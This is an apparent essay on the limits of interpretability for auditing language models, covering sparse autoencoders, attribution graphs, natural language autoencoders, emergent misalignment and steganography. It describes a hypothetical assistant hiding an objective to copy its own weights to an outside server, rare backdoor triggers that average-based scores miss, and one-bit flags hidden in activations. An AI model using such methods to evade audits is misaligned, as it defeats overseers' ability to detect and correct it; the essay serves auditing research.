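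They tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the numbers and two that detect duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against each other, but only 0.01 against networks with the counting algorithms.

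An auditor could use this sort of test to compare a suspect model with a trusted one without describing either. But a mechanism that waits for a rare trigger has no effect on ordinary examples of the task, so it would be among the components the test can change to make variants. The test would then treat models with and without the mechanism as equivalent. The definition of equivalence also depends on which alignment maps we allow. If we allow all of them, Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies again, and almost any network can count as an implementation of almost any interpretation.

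### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem: what makes it true that a physical object is running a particular program? An early answer was that the object's states must correspond, in order, to the program's states. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this condition is trivial. A rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of states, and if we can label those states however we like, we can label them as the steps of any program.

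David Chalmers responded that a program's state has parts, so the object must have corresponding parts that affect one another in the same way. Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. But Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is in effect an even stronger triviality argument, because it holds even when all these causal relations must match.

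Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if *any* map makes the two match, because even a bizarre map gives us a kind of control. With the map, we can set any of the algorithm's variables and get the answer the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

One of their examples is a circuit that computes Y₁ and the final answer but never computes Y₂ separately. We can still work out Y₂ by comparing the other two values, and under a suitable map the circuit implements the two-comparison algorithm. To set Y₁, though, we have to rewire part of the circuit as well as change a value. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes an explanation good, which in their view depends mainly on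 how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs and after further training.

Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, "same" or "different". If she does this by comparing within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows. If she can't, our explanation was too broad. The map we built for the lookup network fails this kind of test because it has no entry for a hexagon.

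There is some evidence that better explanations predict more. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to locate variables inside language models. Knowing these variables helped them predict how the models would behave on variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might then be given a price in Turkish lira.

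### An innocent model and a guilty one

Suppose a coding assistant handles a million test requests properly. An innocent description is "work out what the user needs, and write it". A sinister one is "work out what the user needs, rate from 1 to 10 how much this request would help me copy my own weights to an outside server, and write what the user needs unless the rating is above 9". If no test request rates above 6, the two descriptions give the same answer on every test. With an unrestricted map, both can fit the assistant perfectly, whichever one is true.

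An auditor could therefore accuse an innocent assistant or clear a guilty one. Restricting the auditor to simple maps helps much more with the first mistake. An innocent assistant has no use for the rating, so a map that makes the sinister description fit would probably have to compute the rating itself, and a simple map can't compute much. But a guilty assistant also works out what the user needs, so the innocent description fits it without the map having to compute anything extra. That description is wrong only because it omits the hidden objective.

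The limits do little to prevent this second mistake, as the detector from the previous section shows. Its innocent two-comparison description is false but meets all three limits. The map is linear and as simple as a map can be, and the description generalises to fresh random inputs because almost none of them contain the trigger.

Linear maps could help in a different way, if the auditor thinks to look for the rating itself. Linear probes detected the trigger in the 2024 models, which is encouraging, and Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. However, researchers have mostly searched on the assumption that such variables are linear, so they could easily have missed exceptions. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use a non-linear code, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives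 the position, even though nobody designed that code to be hard to read. A hidden objective might well be encoded linearly, but this isn't guaranteed, so a failed linear search wouldn't show that the objective is absent.

A preference for simple descriptions may make the problem worse. A description with a hidden objective is the innocent description plus an exception, so the innocent one will always be simpler. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows an algorithm except on one input. Strictly, it implements a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception, but they suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more, with the exception treated as an error. That is sensible when the network models a child who occasionally misjudges a face, but in an audit the exception could be the hidden objective.

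Generalisation is the most useful of the three limits, because changing the names was enough to expose the false matches on the untrained language model. But researchers have to choose which new inputs to try. Changing the names tests whether a description depends on particular names, but it doesn't test for triggers unrelated to names.

An auditor can write down a sinister description and look for an input where it and the innocent one imply different behaviour. For the coding assistant, that would be a request that rates 10. If the assistant handles it properly and doesn't recognise it as a test, that sinister description is false. The auditor would have to repeat this for every other sinister description that fits the earlier tests, including any that nobody has thought of.

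## How much of a real model do current explanations leave out?

The innocent description of the guilty coding assistant was wrong only because it left something out. Explanations of real language models leave out far more. For the Claude models discussed below, the main tools miss about a fifth or more of the variation they are meant to reconstruct, and they aren't designed to cover some parts of the computation. How much this matters depends on what the missing part does, which the usual scores don't measure.

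### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually find feature directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reads an activation vector, switches on a few features from a list that can run to millions, and adds up their directions to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the error, which is the part of the vector the chosen features fail to rebuild, and penalises the use of many features at once. Training does nothing to make the features understandable, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Someone has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most, and the name may describe only something that usually accompanies what the feature responds to.

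Even a small reconstruction error can matter. Suppose an activation vector is (3, 4, 1), and the autoencoder has features for the first two numbers but not the third. It rebuilds the vector as (3, 4, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0, 1). The squared length of the error is 1, compared with 3² + 4² + 1² = 26 for the whole vector, so the features account for about 96% of the squared length. But if the next layer uses only the third number, the error contains everything in the vector that affects the answer.

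Researchers therefore also run the model on the rebuilt activations and measure how much worse its predictions get. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

Also in 2024, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the autoencoder's error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length, so the error isn't just noise. The predictable half seemed to contain more unlearned features than the other half, but both halves hurt the model's performance when it ran on rebuilt activations. The texts that smaller autoencoders reconstructed poorly were mostly the same for larger ones, so adding features may not help much where the explanation is weakest.

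### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder shows what a model represents at one point, but not how one feature leads to another. An attribution graph is meant to show those connections for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's method for building these graphs in *Circuit Tracing*.

A language model's attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features that are mostly off. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Replacing the MLP layers with this transcoder gives a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to name.

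In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model goes through a Texas stage, though it also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

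On its own, a replacement model can be a rough copy of the original. The largest one for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, in that the original was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on prompts about an AI agent's memory. Agreement depends heavily on the prompts tested, and these two sets are too different for the higher rate to show progress.

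Agreement on the next word is also a lenient test, because a replacement model could choose the right word while missing much of the computation. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the most likely words in its output.

To study a particular prompt, researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and copy the attention patterns from the original run. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into later features but have no inputs of their own. The exact match is not evidence that the features explain the answer, because the error nodes contain everything the transcoder failed to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

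Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the node's influence on the answer. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that researchers can trace back to the prompt. It is stricter because they can't trace influence back past an error node. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, researchers can trace 64% of the influence back through two steps and 51% through three.

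A representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports 0.902 and 0.617 for the best of four designs, averaged over 100 prompts. The models and prompts differ, but even the highest replacement score leaves about a fifth of the influence untraced. Larger models also seem harder to reconstruct. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the Haiku version had three times as many features.

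*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classifies the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure how well the replacement model works without corrections. The paper argues that a replacement should be able to explain the behaviour by itself and respond to changes as the original does.

### Omissions that leave no error node

An error node shows that something is missing, but the original graphs don't mark what they leave out about attention. They show which information moved between words but not why it moved. In the "Marta Quill" example, a graph would show that the model output "Quill" because "Quill" appeared earlier, but not that an attention head found it by matching the preceding word, "Marta". Ameisen and colleagues had this problem with a prompt about an "Aunt Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of World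 War II, the graph also didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right option.

Researchers have begun to fill this gap. The interpretability website Neuronpedia now offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include interpretable attention components, made with a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

Graphs also normally show only active features, although a feature can matter because it is off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. Inactive features are an even bigger problem for an auditor, because the features that respond to a rare trigger are off on ordinary prompts, so they won't appear in those graphs or cause any error there.

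Researchers then remove most of the nodes so that people can read the graph. In one example, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting. Researchers group and label the remaining nodes largely by hand, which loses more detail.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

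### When the errors matter most

The errors are worrying because they can have a large effect on the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work on feature circuits in which removing one group of error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would match the full model's performance.

Errors can also be concentrated in the cases an auditor cares about most. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was unlike typical text and the transcoder was likely to do badly on it. A trigger for a hidden objective may well be unusual too,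 since otherwise ordinary use would set it off.

### Why averages miss rare behaviour

Most of these scores are averages, and rare behaviour barely affects an average. Suppose an explanation matches a model except on one input in a million. If its loss (a measure of how bad its predictions are) differs from the model's by Δ on that input, the average loss differs by Δ/1,000,000.

The loss on a word is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that after a trigger, a coding model is almost certain to write an insecure command, but the explanation gives that command a probability of one in a million. If the command is a single word, the loss on it differs by ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. If this happens on one word in a million, the average loss changes by

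13.8 / 1,000,000 = 0.0000138.

For comparison, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports that replacing an MLP layer in GPT-2 with a transcoder changes the loss by about 0.0035. The transcoder matches the layer closely on average, but this difference is still 250 times the effect of missing the trigger completely. Even a trivial-looking improvement from 0.0035 to 0.0034 would be about seven times the hidden behaviour's whole contribution to the loss.

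A small average can also hide large errors. If the entire difference of 0.0035 came from one word in a thousand, the loss on those words would rise by about 3.5, and the explanation would give the right word less than a thirtieth of the probability that the model gives it.

When a tool learns by minimising average error, using one of its features for something that occurs once in a million texts barely reduces that error. The tool is therefore more likely to leave rare mechanisms unexplained than common ones.

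Small samples make the problem worse, since they probably won't include a rare trigger. *Cross-Layer TopK* calls 100 prompts a substantial evaluation because each graph takes so much computation.

### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in English instead of listing its features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and Anthropic uses them to audit models before release.

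The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, reads an activation vector and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the prediction is close to the original vector. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for drifting too far from how it wrote after that first stage.

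They measure the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

The tools are scored by the fraction of variance in the activations that they explain. Guessing the mean activation every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. After initial training on summaries, the tools typically scored 0.3 to 0.4. The finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models, leaving 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. These scores cover only the single layer that each tool reads.

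In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the next line. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet as they intended about half the time, usually with "mouse" or "house".

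Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that the tool is easy to use, helps auditors form hypotheses, and can reveal things a model represents but doesn't mention, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. They don't claim that it explains how the model computes anything, and they say it can't currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms the model runs. They also don't know whether it could report information that the model can't put into words, which might include the trigger for a planted behaviour.

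The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading, and training doesn't make these less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and repeated claims, and checking important findings with other methods.

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that the problem is not limited to occasional mistakes, because the reconstructor only needs a description to identify the model's state, not to explain what that state does. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the vector, the second can be false without lowering the score.

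Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much the reconstructor relies on individual claims by deleting them from descriptions. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also hurt more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld think this suggests that the score measures closeness to the right activation, not truth. Also, all the deleted claims were about the text, not about what the model was doing with it.

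Šekrst and Geld are right that a good reconstruction doesn't verify an explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that it does. The two groups disagree about whether checking findings by other means is enough. Šekrst and Geld argue that such checks work for ordinary behaviour but not for a hidden objective in a production model, where nobody has a known answer to check against.

They propose a partial solution, editing the claim about what a state does and checking whether the rebuilt vector changes. If it doesn't, the claim remains unverified. If it does, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This could expose many false claims, but it only tests what the verbaliser wrote, so it would not reveal an objective that the description never mentioned.

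Later experiments confirm that better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the tool on Qwen3-8B. Early training improved every score, but with more training the descriptions became worse at naming a plausible method behind a maths answer and at revealing when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps more with reconstruction.

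They also found that a tool reading one layer could miss information from earlier layers, and that letting it read many layers helped. Describing every word of a long transcript takes too much compute, so they tried averaging the activations over up to 256 positions. Averaging made it easier to detect made-up information that ran through a whole passage, until the window grew longer than the passage. But it also made a secret word harder to find when the descriptions mentioned it mainly at one position.

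### Features, stages and weights

Current work explains features most fully, stages less fully, and weights least. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into splitting a system into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Researchers can now split activations into millions of features, but their descriptions of those features are often too coarse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature. No feature was active on all twelve, so any that seemed to have that meaning must have been more specific.

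Stages are harder because researchers also have to get the connections right. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew from layer to layer, and the predicted size of an effect could be badly wrong. Researchers can therefore use these graphs to identify some broad stages, such as the step from Dallas to Texas, but the graphs are much less reliable for the details of a long chain.

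The clearest success in explaining a model's weights is on a very small task. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working out the last digit along one path and the approximate size along others, then combining them. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature on all of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. Outside such narrow tasks, many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together on ordinary text, so they have no effect there. Researchers can filter these out by checking which features occur together, but they would probably also discard a connection that mattered only after a rare trigger, because it would look just as useless.

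Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler pieces,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ + R,

and looks for pieces of which only a few are needed on any one input. R is whatever the pieces fail to add up to. Researchers can also remove the pieces that seem unnecessary on an input and measure how much the output changes. This approach is attractive for finding hidden objectives because the weights contain a mechanism even when no test activates it. But researchers still use sample inputs to decide which pieces belong together, so they could misinterpret a piece that matters only after a trigger.

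The first demonstrations, in 2025, used toy networks. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* applies a related method to larger models, mostly one matrix at a time. In the largest, Qwen3.5-27B, it decomposes only one of hundreds of matrices.

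## How little room would a hidden objective need?

Current explanations leave out part of a model. Whether a hidden objective could fit in that part depends on how much machinery it needs, and people disagree about whether it needs a little or a lot.

One argument is that a hidden objective would take up so much of a model that an explanation covering most of the model could hardly leave it out. The guilty coding assistant, for example, has the hidden objective of copying its own weights to an outside server. To pursue this in many different situations, it has to know what servers and weights are, recognise opportunities, plan several steps ahead, and keep some record of the goal so that it can resume after an interruption.

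A hidden objective could use machinery the assistant already has for its ordinary work. The assistant needs information about servers to answer users' questions, and it needs to plan to carry out their long tasks. A hidden objective would only have to add a switch that redirects the planning, or change a value in the part that ranks possible actions. Storing the goal could also take very little room, since a changed weight stays the same in every conversation. The vague description "choose the best action" would still fit the model after such a change.

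### The size of a switch

Suppose a model has eight billion weights, and its activations at each word form a vector h of 4,096 numbers. Suppose also that the model already represents "nobody will review this code" along a direction a, and that adding another direction, b, to h makes its later layers write insecure code. One extra neuron could connect the two. It would add b to h whenever a·h exceeded a threshold. That takes 4,096 weights to read a, 4,096 to write b, and one number for the threshold, or 8,193 in total, about 0.0001% of the model.

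This estimate holds only if a and b already exist. If the model had no general way to write insecure code, the neuron would have nothing to activate.

Researchers can test how much a small change does by fine-tuning with an adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices. The thinnest kind has rank one, which means that the two matrices are a single column b and a single row aᵀ:

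W′h = (W + b aᵀ)h = Wh + b(a·h).

Like the neuron, a rank-1 adapter reads one direction and writes one direction, but it has no threshold. If the weight matrix W has 5,120 rows and columns, it contains about 26 million weights, while the adapter has only 10,240. Researchers often put an adapter on every matrix. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7.6 billion weights, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts about 2.5 million trainable numbers at rank 1 (about 0.03% of the model) and 81 million at rank 32 (about 1%).

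### Small changes with broad effects

Most of the relevant experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave much more widely. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to coding after being fine-tuned to write insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. The rate depends heavily on which questions are used. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the 20% comes from eight selected questions, and the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

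In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced it in a model with 14 billion weights by training one such adapter on risky financial advice.

Drake and Eberstadt varied the size of the change and found that the smallest one produced the most misaligned answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and asked it the eight questions, none of which mentions code. With rank-one adapters, 10.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and it was about 0.3% when training could change every weight.

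Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-one adapter has too little room for a separate mechanism that writes insecure code. In their account, training instead strengthens a "misaligned persona" direction that the model already has and that happens to produce some insecure code. With more room, training can build the separate mechanism without strengthening the persona. Their account is plausible, but the pattern isn't universal. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank, and training every weight of the 32-billion-weight model on openly bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned.

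Nadaf got a similar effect without changing any weights. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the two sets of activations gave him a few "persona" directions. When he added these directions to the original model's activations at increasing strengths, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers. The model evidently had the means to give such answers before anyone trained it on bad advice, though this is one author's work on one model.

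Removing a very small share of a model's weights can also have a large effect. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that help a model comply with harmful requests but matter little for harmless tasks. In models with 8 to 32 billion weights, they set 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights to zero, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the smallest model. Compliance with harmful requests dropped sharply, even when they used tricks that normally get past a model's refusals. A different small set of weights contributed to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more broadly. Removing those weights before fine-tuning reduced the broad misbehaviour, and the model still learned the narrow task.

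Orgad and colleagues note that these weights are only part of the mechanism. When they kept only those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed, because harmful answers also depend on its general language ability. Both arguments about size are partly right, because the complete mechanism is enormous but the part that distinguishes it from ordinary work can be very small.

The smallest change was in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get most of the benefit. Morris and colleagues think the model may already have had the knowledge, so training only had to change its style, for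 instance by making its answers longer.

But 13 numbers can alter a great many weights, because each number controls the strength of a fixed random pattern spread across the model's matrices. Although the change contains very little information, someone comparing the weights before and after would find differences almost everywhere.

### Is there one general switch?

As far as anyone knows, none of these models had a hidden objective. The misaligned ones misbehaved openly on ordinary questions, and often enough for a short test to reveal it. A tendency to give bad answers is also not the same as a goal.

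*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against a single switch that works everywhere. The study used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 test questions were from the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave their worst answers to the questions closest to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and how "evil" a judge rated the answers. For the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

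Li and colleagues also took the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model *more* misaligned. Nadaf, by contrast, found that persona directions for code, medicine, finance and sports overlapped far more than chance would predict. The two studies used different methods to find their directions, and a partly shared mechanism would fit both results. If the mechanism is only partly shared, an objective that had to operate in very different situations might need several small changes.

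The effect is also fragile. Rao and colleagues at first found that training on about 40 examples of safe financial advice returned a misaligned model to normal, and that further training on risky advice then had no effect. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

I therefore don't find the size argument very reassuring. Pursuing a goal takes a lot of machinery, but an assistant without a hidden objective has most of the same machinery, so an auditor learns very little from finding it. The argument is more convincing for goals that require skills the model never uses in ordinary work, but there are fewer such goals as companies train models to carry out long tasks by themselves.

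### A second message under a correct label

A hidden objective might not need the unexplained remainder, because a correctly labelled feature can also carry other information. Suppose a feature is labelled "this is Python code". Its strength is near 0 on other text and about 5 on Python, and turning it up makes the model write Python, so the label is right. But its strength could be 5.0 when someone is likely to review the code and 5.1 when nobody is. The label would still pass both tests, even though the feature would also encode whether review is likely.

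This is steganography, hiding a message inside something that appears to carry only another message. In the classic version of the problem, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. Traditional definitions call the hidden message secure if the warden can't statistically distinguish their letters from innocent ones. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that applying this test to a language model's written reasoning is circular, because researchers would already have to know which examples contain hidden messages in order to collect innocent ones. The same difficulty applies to activations.

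Their alternative is to measure how useful the message is to different readers. The receiver knows the code, and the "sentinel" is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. The steganographic gap is

Δ = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀),

where R is the receiver's best score on some task, S is the sentinel's, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the message. Suppose a piece of written reasoning contains hidden hints for difficult programming tests. Without it, both models pass 40% of the tests. With it, the receiver passes 90% and the sentinel 55%. The gap is 50 − 15 = 35 percentage points, so 70% of the benefit is available only to the receiver.

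A message is thus hidden only relative to an observer. If the sentinel learns to decode the message, the gap disappears, even though the message is unchanged. We could apply this to the Python feature by treating the model's later layers as the receiver and a predictor that knows only the feature's label as the sentinel. But the gap also depends on the task. If the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone will review the code it writes, the flag is useless and the gap is zero, so an auditor has to choose a task where the flag affects the model's behavior.

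Hidden messages can arise without anyone designing a code. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pursue a hidden objective while its written reasoning gives a monitor no sign of it.

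### How much could the remainder carry?

A standard result in information theory, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, limits how much information a signal can carry. Per dimension, the limit is

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits,

where S is the signal's average squared size and N is the noise's. The square root of 1 + S/N is roughly the number of levels that a reader can tell apart, and the logarithm converts that number into bits.

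Suppose the unexplained part of an activation vector has 100 times the power of the noise. Each dimension could then hold about 10 distinguishable levels, or 3.33 bits. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 4,096 × 3.33 ≈ 13,600 bits, which is enough for about 1,700 characters of plain text, while a flag for a trigger needs only one bit.

Better explanations would shrink the unexplained part, but the limit falls slowly.

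| Strength of the unexplained part relative to noise | Bits per dimension | Bits in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.33 | 13,600 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 7,100 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2,048 |
| 0.01 | 0.0072 | 29 |
| 0.00034 | 0.00024 | 1 |

Researchers would have to make the unexplained part about 300,000 times weaker than in the first row to bring the limit down to a single bit. Even when the signal is much weaker than the noise in every dimension, a reader can detect a flag by adding up thousands of faint traces of it.

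The calculation makes generous assumptions. It assumes that the message can use the whole unexplained part, although much of that part presumably serves the model's ordinary functions. It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally strong in every dimension, and that whatever reads the message can decode it with perfect knowledge of the code. Getting close to the limit requires elaborate codes spread over many uses of the channel, and training may never produce one.

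What counts as noise is also unclear, since a network's arithmetic is essentially repeatable. Noise could mean rounding errors, or the activity of other features that the reader can't separate from the message. If rounding were the only noise, the ratio could be far above 100. Whatever the noise, 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each can carry at most 65,536 bits.

So 13,600 bits is an upper limit under these assumptions and is no evidence that any model hides messages this way. In practice, this means researchers can't exclude a one-bit flag just by reconstructing activations more accurately.

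Examining the remainder alone may not reveal a message either. Suppose an explained feature carries one random bit, the remainder carries another, and the secret is whether the two differ. Either bit alone reveals nothing about the secret, but together they determine it. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) analyses such hiding by dividing a model's internal state into a part tied to the visible text and the slack left over. It proves that if the slack has too little room, the part tied to the text must carry some information about the secret, so an auditor has reason to search the explained part as well.

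### Something has to read the message

A message in the activations has no effect unless a later part of the network reads it. The flag in the Python feature is harmless if every later layer treats 5.0 and 5.1 alike. An auditor can therefore look for the part that reads the message instead of the message itself. That part has to be in the weights even when no trigger is present.

The best reply to the capacity calculation is that a 13,600-bit message would be useless without machinery to decode it and act on it. A complicated code needs complicated machinery, which might be large enough to find. This argument is weakest for the one-bit flag, since a single neuron can read it.

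The difficulty of finding that neuron depends on what the auditor knows. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, so a neuron whose input weights point clearly along a known direction stands out. For the Python feature, the auditor knows the direction and can list the neurons that respond to it. Most of them will serve legitimate functions, so the auditor still has to find out whether any of them reacts to the difference between 5.0 and 5.1. If the message is along an unknown direction in the remainder, the auditor has no such list, because every neuron responds to some direction and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

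Researchers who had a clean model for comparison have found parts of a model that carry a small change. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used rank-32 adapters to train three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each head moved the original model's activations towards a misaligned direction. Then they replaced the top five heads' outputs with those the original model's heads would have produced.

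| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies, which is encouraging for the search, although the final test used only nine questions. Haseeb and Tahir also had the original model and 50 pairs of good and bad answers. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no bad answers to start from, and may have no clean model if the objective arose early in training.

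Even with that help, more than a tenth of the answers were still misaligned, so the search missed something. Nadaf got a similar result when he removed his persona directions from the activations of a model that was already misaligned. Adding those directions had been enough to cause misalignment, but removing them eliminated only 36% of it. He couldn't tell whether the rest arose through other mechanisms or the removal was too weak.

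An auditor could also use the decoder argument to erase possible messages without finding the components that read them. The auditor would set each feature to the strength its label predicts, discard the remainder, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Like causal scrubbing, this would miss a flag that is off on every input tested. A company could instead run the model this way all the time, so that no such message reached a component that could read it. With current tools, this would make the model much less capable, given how much worse GPT-4 became when it ran on rebuilt activations.

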